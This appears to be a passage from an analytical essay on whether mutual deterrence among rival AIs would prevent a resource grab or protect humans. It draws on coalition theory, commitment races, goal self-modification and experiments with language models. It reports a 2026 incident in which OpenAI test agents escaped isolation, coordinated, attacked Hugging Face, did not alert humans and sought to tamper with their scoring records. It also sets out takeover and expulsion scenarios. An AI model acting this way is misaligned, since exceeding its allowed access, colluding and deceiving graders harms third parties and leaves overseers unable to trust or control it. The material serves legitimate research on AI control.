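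In a group of four, three members can often expel the fourth and then stay together. Since the remaining members share in proportion to power, each wants partners that are only just strong enough. If a member with power 10 joins the three above, they expel it even though it is the strongest, because it would end up ruling alone in any trio that included it. If the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the other three expel the weakest, because they are the only trio that can last.

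Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when members have nearly equal power, only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last. Each size is one more than twice the previous one, because a coalition lasts when the next smaller lasting coalition is just short of a majority within it.

| Number of nearly equal AIs | Number that remain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 |
| 7 to 14 | 7 |
| 15 to 30 | 15 |
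| 63 to 126 | 63 |

Among ten nearly equal AIs, seven would expel the other three. Six could outvote the other four, but the six would then expel three of their own, so the three who expect to be expelled would refuse to join. A group of seven is stable. Four of its members could outvote the other three, but those four would then expel one of their own. That member would refuse to join, and the remaining three would not have a majority. The seven would expel the three strongest AIs to keep the largest shares for themselves, and each would then have about 14.3% of everything instead of about 10%. The three could be expelled even if they had not defected or broken any rule.

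Reay's group of ten would therefore be unstable even if no AI attempted a grab alone. He assumes the other nine AIs act as a single force and only against defectors, but in this model any majority that could last is a threat to everyone outside it.

### When the numbers change

The pattern of 1, 3, 7 and 15 requires every larger group to be stronger than every smaller one. This holds for ten AIs if each AI's power is within 9% of some common level. If the AIs are exactly equal, the sizes that last are instead 1, 2, 4 and 8. A pair lasts because neither member is stronger than the other, but a trio does not, because any two members can safely expel the third. Eight of ten equal AIs would therefore expel the other two. Copies of one model running on equal numbers of chips might come close to being equal.

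Making expulsion harder does not always protect members. Suppose attackers need 58% of the power instead of a bare majority, perhaps because defence is easier than attack. In the trio with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker members hold 58.3% and can expel the strongest. Under majority rule, the weakest would refuse to join in, because its partner could then expel it. Under the 58% requirement, its partner's 57.1% of the pair's power is too little to do that, so the weakest can safely help expel the strongest. With ten nearly equal AIs, eight expel two if the requirement is 70%, but all ten stay if it is 85%.

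Lasting coalitions are also fragile. Under majority rule, a self-enforcing coalition always stops being self-enforcing if it gains or loses one member. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with the Politburo, the body that ruled the Soviet Union. Of the 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952, 28 had died by the end of 1952, including 17 whom the Politburo itself had decided to execute. After Stalin died in 1953, Lavrentiy Beria was the most powerful man in the country, but his colleagues removed him in a coup within four months. In the model, five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 form a stable coalition, but if the strongest dies, the three weakest expel the next strongest. The economists chose these cases to illustrate their theory and admit that Soviet politics was much more complicated, so the cases show that such purges happen, but not how often the theory predicts them.

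This fragility can make members less willing to punish a defector. Suppose seven AIs have formed a lasting coalition and one of them attempts a grab. If the other six destroy it, three of them will then expel the other three. An AI that expects to be expelled gains nothing from destroying the defector, so it has little reason to help. The six might do better to disarm the defector and take some of its resources, while leaving it enough power to preserve the balance.

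The model also assumes that the larger side always wins and that the war destroys almost nothing. If k is 2, seven AIs would beat three only 84% of the time. Each of the seven could then expect 12.1% of everything, which is still more than 10%, but a war that destroyed more than about a sixth of the resources would bring that share below 10%. If k is 1, any damage at all would make the attack a mistake, as it would for a lone attacker.

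Uncertainty about who would win a fight also weakens the fear of being next. Among three nearly equal AIs, the weaker of two plotters refuses to attack the third because it knows that its partner would then defeat it. If that later fight would be a coin toss, the danger does not deter a risk-neutral AI. With k at 2, two of the three have an 80% chance of beating the third, after which each has an even chance of taking everything. Each can therefore expect an average of 40% of the resources, more than the third it already has. Only damage can deter these two, and the fighting would have to destroy more than a sixth of the resources.

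Patience matters too, because the model counts only what members have at the end, and an impatient member may care more about what it gets before then. Suppose the weaker plotter would have half of everything until its partner expelled it n rounds later. With discount factor d, plotting is worth (1 − dⁿ)/2 of everything to it, while loyalty is worth a third, so it stays loyal if dⁿ is at least one third. If its partner would turn on it after one round, a discount factor of one third is enough, but if the partner would wait ten rounds, it needs about 0.90. Impatient AIs would therefore break up a trio that patient ones would preserve. Clippy is so patient that it would join a plot only if its partner promised it more than a million years of safety.

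All of this assumes that the AIs cannot make binding promises. If they could, by merging or by reading one another's code, six of the ten could expel the other four and keep peace among themselves permanently.

### Whether the balance would protect humans

The model is a formal test of Hanson's argument that robbing one group endangers the next. The argument holds for members with substantial power. In the group of three, the weaker plotter protects the intended victim even without sympathy, because removing the victim would upset the balance of power that keeps the plotter safe.

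Humans might have almost no power, say 0.1 alongside three AIs with 3, 4 and 5. The three AIs can expel the humans and their coalition will last without them, so none of the three has reason to fear being expelled next. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in general, adding members whose combined power is small enough does not change which coalition ends up ruling. The precedent argument therefore fails for a party this weak, as long as everyone knows the balance of power exactly.

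If humans had slightly more power, at 1.5, the two weaker AIs would ally with them and expel the strongest AI. The AI with power 3 would get 35% of the resources instead of the 25% it would have in a trio of AIs, and the AI with power 4 would get 47% instead of 33%. Humans would get 18%. This coalition lasts because the humans' power is greater than the difference in power between the two AIs, so neither AI can dominate the group alone.

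The more equal the AIs are, the less power humans need to tip the balance. If three AIs had powers of 0.99, 1 and 1.01, humans would need just over 0.01. With seven AIs spaced 1% apart, humans would need about 0.09, because they would have to tip a contest between two groups of three. These figures are not literal estimates, since a 1% advantage would rarely decide a real war. But they suggest that humans would be safer controlling something that could swing a conflict between AIs, such as a reserve of chips or electricity, than relying on being harmless. That protection would last only while the AIs stayed nearly equal and humans could still deliver the reserve to one side.

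The precedent argument could still partly hold under uncertainty. Expelling humans with a power of 0.1 would increase each AI's holdings by only about 0.8%. If an AI thought that doing so raised its own chance of being expelled later by more than about 0.8 percentage points, it should refuse. Because the gain is so small, even a modest loss from expelling humans would also deter the AIs. But in the model, members' shares follow their power, so humans who are allowed to stay would still lose whatever they owned beyond 0.8% of the total.

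### Whether Clippy would heed the threat

A threat deters an AI only if the AI takes it into account when choosing what to do. Some writers on decision theory hold that a rational agent should refuse to yield to threats, because its willingness to yield makes it worth threatening. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas a successful bargain gives nobody a reason to do harm.

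Mikhail Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends a less rigid policy that Yudkowsky devised. Suppose Toothy proposes how to divide ten units of computing power, and Clippy can either accept or leave both of them with nothing. If Toothy offers 4 and keeps 6, Clippy accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. Toothy then gets slightly less than 5 units on average, so it would have done better to propose an equal split. If Toothy offers only 1, Clippy accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, which again keeps Toothy's average below 5. Toothy therefore has no incentive to demand more than a fair share, but the two still reach a deal most of the time if they disagree only a little about what is fair.

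Deterrence would fail if Clippy treated the punishing group's warning as a threat it should not give in to. But Samin agrees with a commenter under his essay that an act someone would carry out anyway, for its own benefit, is not a threat in the relevant sense. A borrower who ignores a bank's warning about repossession loses the house, because the bank wants its money back whether or not the warning changes the borrower's behaviour. Similarly, nine AIs under attack would fight to save themselves even if doing so could never influence anyone, so Clippy cannot make them give up by refusing to back down. An extortionist has no such reason to harm a victim who will never give in.

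The distinction is less reassuring about members that would be worse off if they fought. If joining would use up 5% of an AI's resources and improve its chance of survival by 0.3 percentage points, it would not join for its own sake, so its promise to join is an attempt to influence Clippy. If Clippy refused to yield to such promises, it would count only the members that have their own reason to fight.

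Samin makes a similar point about crime. He thinks imprisonment makes sense because it stops people from committing more crimes, but that punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter agents. Another commenter replied that a state benefits from carrying out its punishments because others are watching, and that a population of smarter people should be able to make deterrence work at least as well. Samin answered that such people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly. The dispute matters more for what the group does to an AI it has already disarmed, since destroying that AI would mainly serve to warn the rest. It hardly affects resistance to a grab in progress.

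Because Clippy itself is a pure maximiser, it would give in to any threat it believed, including an extortionist's, unless it found a way to commit to resisting.

Binding itself would not be a complete defence. Another commenter on Samin's essay points out that targets want to commit to refusing every threat so that nobody bothers to threaten them, while threateners want to commit to punishing every refusal so that targets give in. If both have already committed when they meet, the threatener carries out the threat and both are worse off.

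### Races to commit first

Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents who care only about future consequences have a strong incentive to commit before they learn what others have committed to, since an agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own can only adapt to it. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. The agents would all do better if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

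He imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullies severely but differ about what counts as bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

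Two reasonable rules for dividing resources can clash. Suppose Clippy can use any amount of metal, but Toothy needs only half of the supply to make all the toothbrushes it wants. The Nash solution gives each of them half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Clippy two thirds and Toothy one third, so that each achieves two thirds of what it could with all the metal. If Toothy has committed to fighting for half and Clippy has committed to fighting for two thirds, no division of the metal satisfies both.

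Commitments can also collide even when both sides understand the danger. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* (2026) considers two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. Suppose they split the resource equally if neither locks in a demand, a lone committer gets 60% and leaves the other 40%, and a clash leads to a war that destroys half the resource. In the equilibrium where both AIs randomise, each locks in its demand 40% of the time, so they go to war 16% of the time. If war would destroy four fifths of the resource, the chance of war falls to about 6%.

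The same problem could divide the ten AIs. Clippy might bind itself to fight unless the others gave it a fifth of everything. If they gave in, each of the other nine would lose about 1.1% of everything, or 11% of what it owns, which might be less than it would lose in a war. But Toothy and the rest would see the demand succeed and could then make the same demand, and ten AIs cannot each have a fifth. To prevent this, the group would have to commit to rejecting such demands before any member made one, and all ten would have to understand that commitment in the same way.

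Samin thinks smart agents probably would not take part in commitment races, because a policy like his removes the gain from going first. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, such a policy makes it irrational to threaten an agent once the threatener knows about the policy, but the threatener may have committed itself earlier, when it expected its target to behave differently. Kokotajlo says he is not certain that the problem is serious, but he worries that AIs could make lifelong commitments much more easily than people, by altering their own code, and might do so before they have enough experience to choose them well.

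The Center proposes making failed bargaining less destructive, which AIs could do without first agreeing on what is fair. Two AIs might agree to settle any clash between their demands with a simulated war, which would leave the real factories intact. Each would keep making the same demands, so neither would lose bargaining power. But less destructive conflict encourages higher demands. In the example above, if a clash destroyed nothing, both AIs would always demand 60%. The Center therefore expects AIs to accept such an arrangement only if it does not lead their partners to demand more. It thinks advanced AIs will probably use these arrangements by default, but that an early commitment by an AI or its developers could rule them out by mistake.

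### Changing goals to make threats credible

An AI could also make its threats believable by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI would normally protect its goals, because a paperclip maximiser that stopped valuing paperclips would make fewer of them. It has reason to change them if three conditions hold:

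- It expects the change to serve its present goals.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Those agents can at least partly observe what its goals are.

An AI in the punishing group could come to value punishing defectors for its own sake. If fighting uses up 5% of an AI's resources and the ninth fighter gains only 0.3%, the ninth would have to value taking part at about 4.7% of its resources to be willing to fight. If this deterred Clippy, the AI would lose nothing by having the new goal, because it would never have to act on it. But members would prefer that others make the change. Three AIs would fight even without new goals, so the first three to change would only let those three stay out of the fight. Deterrence improves only when a fourth changes, which raises the stopping rate from 90% to 94%.

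The same method would let an AI refuse blackmail by making it value refusal so highly that giving in was never worthwhile. The hard part is deciding what counts as blackmail. Miller and colleagues compare a player who demands at least $80 out of $100 with one who asks for $50, and with a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays. An AI that had a poor definition of blackmail might refuse ordinary trades or be unable to bribe an enemy to change sides.

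An AI's ability to change its own goals can also reduce trust. If an AI can break a promise and then regain its partners' trust by visibly making itself honest, it loses less by cheating, and its partners know this. They may also fear that it has hidden a program that will later restore its old goals. An AI that has changed sincerely would share that fear, since its earlier self might have planted such a program and erased its memory of doing so.

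A series of changes to an AI's goals can leave it with the opposite of what it first wanted. In one example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both products. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their new standards, the extra thumbtacks from joining it would outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximiser has consented to each change and ends up trying to rid the universe of paperclips. To prevent this, it should have agreed to the alliance only if its new goals also forbade any later change that was worse by its original goals, though that restriction would make it a less flexible ally.

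Humans could benefit if an AI changed its own goals early enough. Miller and colleagues tell a story about a paperclip maximiser that still fears being switched off. It knows that its programmers would not trust a promise, so it alters its goals to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check. When it later becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. This works only if the programmers can tell a real change from a pretended one, and if the AI makes the change while it still has something to fear from them.

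## What present AI systems do when defection can be punished

Researchers have put AI systems into games where the other players can punish a defector. Most of these experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The results give some idea of whether the threat of punishment changes what AI systems do, and of who benefits when they cooperate.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

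In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their opponents included ten simple programs, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which answers one defection by defecting for the rest of the match. Before each move, a model received the rules, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after that round, and an instruction to maximise its total score. The chance of ending was 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds.

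The only available punishment was to defect in later rounds. The three settings correspond to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, so in theory it is possible in the first two settings but not in the third. Against grim trigger in the third setting, a player that always defects can expect 5.33 points, while one that always cooperates can expect only 4.

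The table shows how often the newer Google and OpenAI models cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory well, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most when matches were likely to be short, which is when cooperation made least sense. In one explanation, it wrote that the match had a 75% chance of ending, but it cooperated anyway because this might build trust if the match went on. It usually retaliated after an opponent exploited it, but it did not account for how little reason opponents have to fear retaliation in such short matches.

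Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. Their similar average scores per move, 2.21 and 2.17, do not show that cooperating was nearly as good as defecting, because GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when some players still cooperated, while Gemini's average includes the later phases, when defectors mostly met other defectors. The models' instructions covered only the match in progress, so the prospect of elimination could not have influenced their choices.

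The models knew only the chance that a match would end after each round, so the tournaments did not test whether they would reason backwards from a known last round. Gemini referred to the length of the match in about 94% of the explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros sampled, compared with 76% for OpenAI's models. 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* wrongly described this as almost always mentioning how many rounds were left. Such explanations do not always reveal why a model made its choice, but one of Gemini's mistakes suggests that its reasoning mattered. In a rare case where it cooperated in the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, it had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, rather than 1.33.

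A threat also deters only a player that knows about it. In the 10% tournament, Gemini cooperated with grim-trigger players in only 70% of rounds. It could not find out how unforgiving they were without defecting first.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also say that Gemini adapted to its opponents. It forgave more defections when the tournament always included a player that moved at random, and it cooperated more when most of its opponents were language models or copies of itself. But Gemini wasn't told who its opponents were and had no memory of earlier matches, so it was probably just responding to the different histories of moves that different opponents produced. The effect of the ending probability is better evidence of adaptation, because the models were told that probability before every move.

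The final tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. The models differed greatly in how readily they forgave. The last column below gives the estimated average score per round for a partner that always defected in a long match, assuming that each model's choices depend only on the previous round.

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after mutual defection | Average payoff of a constant defector |
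|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 40% | 3.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 16% | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 1.57 |

Mutual cooperation yields 3, so by this estimate a partner could do slightly better by always defecting against Claude than by cooperating with it. In practice, all three models cooperated in more than 92% of rounds. Claude's forgiveness worked because its partners seldom tried to exploit it, and no one could count on a paperclip maximiser to show the same restraint.

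These were small models even in 2025, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each main setting only once. The prisoner's dilemma is also among the most discussed games in language models' training data, so Gemini might have recalled the textbook lesson to defect in a one-shot game rather than worked out that defection scores better in a short match.

### Paying to punish free riders

In these tournaments, a player could punish a defector without giving up anything in that round, but members of a group that punishes defectors may have to give something up to do so. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would do this. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided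 it equally among the copies.

If all seven agents contribute all 20 of their tokens, each gets back 32. But each token an agent contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to that agent, so an agent that keeps all 20 is about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them, whatever the others do.

At the start of each round, the agents also chose between two groups with separate pools. In one group, members could spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish one another after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. In the other group, agents could not reward or punish, and they kept these further tokens.

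Punishment was cheap in this game. If all seven agents were in the first group and one contributed nothing, the other six could spend one token each to take 18 from it, which is more than it gained by not contributing. Even a member that paid all six tokens itself would recover them within two rounds if the free rider then contributed fully, because each member would get another 4.6 tokens a round. That member would do even better if another member paid. The experimenters reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could track a particular free rider from round to round or become known for punishing.

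Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared the models with people who had played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. They counted any contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding. The table gives the results for the people and for seven of the nine model versions.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with punishment | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
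|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often. Rewards can also deter free-riding if members withhold them from free riders. But the others would have to give each contributor 16 tokens in every round to outweigh the 15.4 tokens that a free rider gains. Punishment costs them six tokens, and only when somebody free-rides.

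The threat of punishment does not seem to explain why the first three models cooperated. GPT-4o mini's agents spent 41% of their turns in the group where nobody could punish them, and they never free-rode there either. They seem to have contributed out of a general tendency to cooperate, perhaps acquired in training.

Of the o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, o1-mini came closest to the self-interested player of game theory. It chose the group without punishment 72% of the time, and in one explanation it argued that it would do best to contribute nothing there because nothing enforced cooperation. Punishment deters little if a defector can leave, and o1-mini mostly avoided the punishers instead of obeying them. Its agents finished with an average of 597 tokens, about what they would have had if nobody had ever contributed, while GPT-4o's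 finished with 721.

At high effort, o3-mini punished the most relative to its rewards and did worst. Its agents averaged 37 tokens a round, fewer than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. Contributions add tokens to the game and rewards only move them between agents, so punishment must have caused the loss. This was a single run, but it illustrates Taylor's warning that the power to punish can leave everyone worse off.

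Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often cooperate less than other models. Their comparison between models supports this, but the difference does not seem to come from the amount of reasoning. When o3-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The instructions also gave the models no goal, so the results show what these models did by default in early 2025. A model told to collect as many tokens as possible might have behaved quite differently.

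### Price wars and the customers who pay

In both of these games, cooperation benefits everyone affected, but in a market, sellers can use the same kind of punishment to cooperate against their customers. Suppose two sellers each pay $4 for an item that 100 customers will buy at any price up to $10. Prices are in whole dollars, and customers choose the cheaper seller or divide equally if the prices match. If both sellers charge $10, each earns $300. If one cuts its price to $9, it makes every sale and earns $500, while the other earns nothing. If a price war then brings both down to $6, each earns $100.

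These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in hundreds of dollars, so two sellers with discount factors of at least 0.5 can keep the price at $10, because each knows that undercutting would start a price war. Together they earn $400 more per round than they would in a price war, all of it paid by customers. Defecting in this game means offering customers a better deal, and the punishment is meant to prevent that.

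Software makes the threat of punishment more effective. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI-run firms, describes how automated pricing speeds up monitoring and retaliation. If a shop compares prices once a month, a rival can undercut it for weeks before the shop responds, but a program that checks every hour leaves the rival only an hour of extra sales. These programs are already common on large platforms such as Amazon Marketplace.

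In the best-known experiment on this, Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied pricing programs that learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one of them cut its price, the others punished it with a price war, then gradually returned to high prices. According to *Institutional AI*, research on such programs shows that the stability of high prices depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe, which fits the theory of repeated games.

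In one way, these programs are better stand-ins for Clippy than chatbots are, because they pursue only profit and have not learned from human writing that cooperation is good. Their behaviour therefore supports the claim that retaliation can make an agent cooperate even if it cares nothing for its partners. But they learned what happens to defectors by defecting many times, which an AI considering a grab for all the world's resources could not do.

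Firms run by language models can also divide a market between them. In a 2024 experiment that *Institutional AI* set out to replicate, such firms repeatedly chose how much of several products to sell. They came to specialise in different products, although they could only remember earlier rounds and could not talk to one another directly. This looks like the peace that Yudkowsky and Soares expect among AIs, in which each AI takes a share and the rest of the world has no say. However, specialising can be profitable without any threat of retaliation, so the division alone does not show that such a threat maintained it.

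Customers may not be protected by having AI agents of their own. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which customers shopped through language models. Online platforms and their sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the models' biases, and customers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had no agreement. Humans who rely on AI advisers to deal with more powerful AIs could have the same problem, even if the advisers are honest.

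Even so, customers are in a much stronger position than humans facing Clippy would be. They can refuse to buy, and can turn to courts that are more powerful than the sellers. The sellers also need customers to have money to spend, whereas Clippy could take what it wanted.

### Agents that joined an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent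 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

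METR found only a few agents that held back or objected:

- One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part.
- One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that cast the veto had itself made some of the attack's main breakthroughs.
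- One avoided actions that might have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines, but continued with the rest of the attack.
- One came across a leaked private key and asked the board to contain the leak urgently.

Between three and six agents considered alerting humans, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. A few took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were a proper authority. METR describes no agent that tried to stop the attack as a whole or punish the attackers.

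This is discouraging for Hanson's hope that potential informers would make it dangerous to recruit AIs for a plot against humans. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had just a 0.25% chance of reporting, the chance that none did would have been only about 5%. At that rate, a plotter that needed 50 allies would avoid being reported 88% of the time. But nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so their choices were far from independent. They also had no reason to expect a reward for reporting or a penalty for keeping quiet, and Hanson's argument depends on that penalty. The incident therefore shows that agents may not report one another spontaneously, but not what they would do if they expected to be penalized for keeping quiet.

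The agents did enforce some rules among themselves. They used messages such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage shared work, and they urged one another to keep promises. One agent agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its chances on its own task, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result could help hundreds of others, and the first agent seems to have decided to go ahead.

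After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published signing keys by the end of 13 July. A signature proves who sent a message but not that the sender will keep its word, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Some agents ignored the holds, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. METR describes persuasion and occasional conflict, but no penalties for breaking the rules.

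These agents therefore cooperated for reasons other than fear of one another. Many were working on similar problems and expected to benefit from what the others discovered. In METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program that would score their work, and 21 showed a wish to help their peers or the group. METR noticed no attempts to free-ride. Clippy and Toothy would have no such goodwill towards each other, so we can learn little from cooperation among near-identical agents about how rivals with conflicting goals would behave.

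The agents did face one threat from the test itself. They believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and fail them if they had cheated. OpenAI was not running this check, but the belief should have discouraged cheating. Instead, many agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and at least a fifth of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their records.

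This may be because many of the agents had nothing to gain from honesty. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks may be impossible to complete in the intended way, so an honest agent given one of these tasks would fail too. Clippy would be in the same position if it expected to gain nothing by cooperating.

Agents that thought they had already ruined their chances of passing were willing to take more risks. One of them still had plenty of time left but agreed to end its run early for an experiment, reasoning that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". By contrast, an agent that expected to pass abandoned a risky experiment that was almost finished. It estimated that the experiment could improve its chances by less than 5% and might have a more than 20% chance of ruining them. These few cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the view that a threat works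 only on an agent that still has something to lose.

METR's figures are also less certain than they may appear. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and judging the agents too charitably. They noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. They could easily have missed an agent that objected quietly, but they probably would not have missed a large number that tried to stop the rest.

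### A closer test of Clippy's choice

None of these systems had a fixed long-term goal that it would fail to achieve if it were destroyed. When a language model loses a prisoner's dilemma, it loses points that don't affect it after the match. OpenAI's agents could end their own runs, and some did, but those runs would have ended soon anyway, whereas Clippy would lose its whole future if it were destroyed.

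A closer test would give ten agents conflicting goals and equal shares of a resource that each needed over a long simulated future. Any agent could try to seize everything, and the experimenters would announce the chance that the others would stop it. If the agents behaved like Clippy and expected the others not to try, they would try when that chance was 80% but not when it was 95%. If they cooperated in both cases, as GPT-4o mini's record suggests it might, something other than deterrence would be restraining them. The experimenters could then add an eleventh agent that owned a little of the resource but could not help stop anyone, and see whether the ten took its share.

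Even this experiment would only simulate destruction. A model that realised it was being tested might cooperate to please the experimenters, or attempt a grab because nothing real was at stake.
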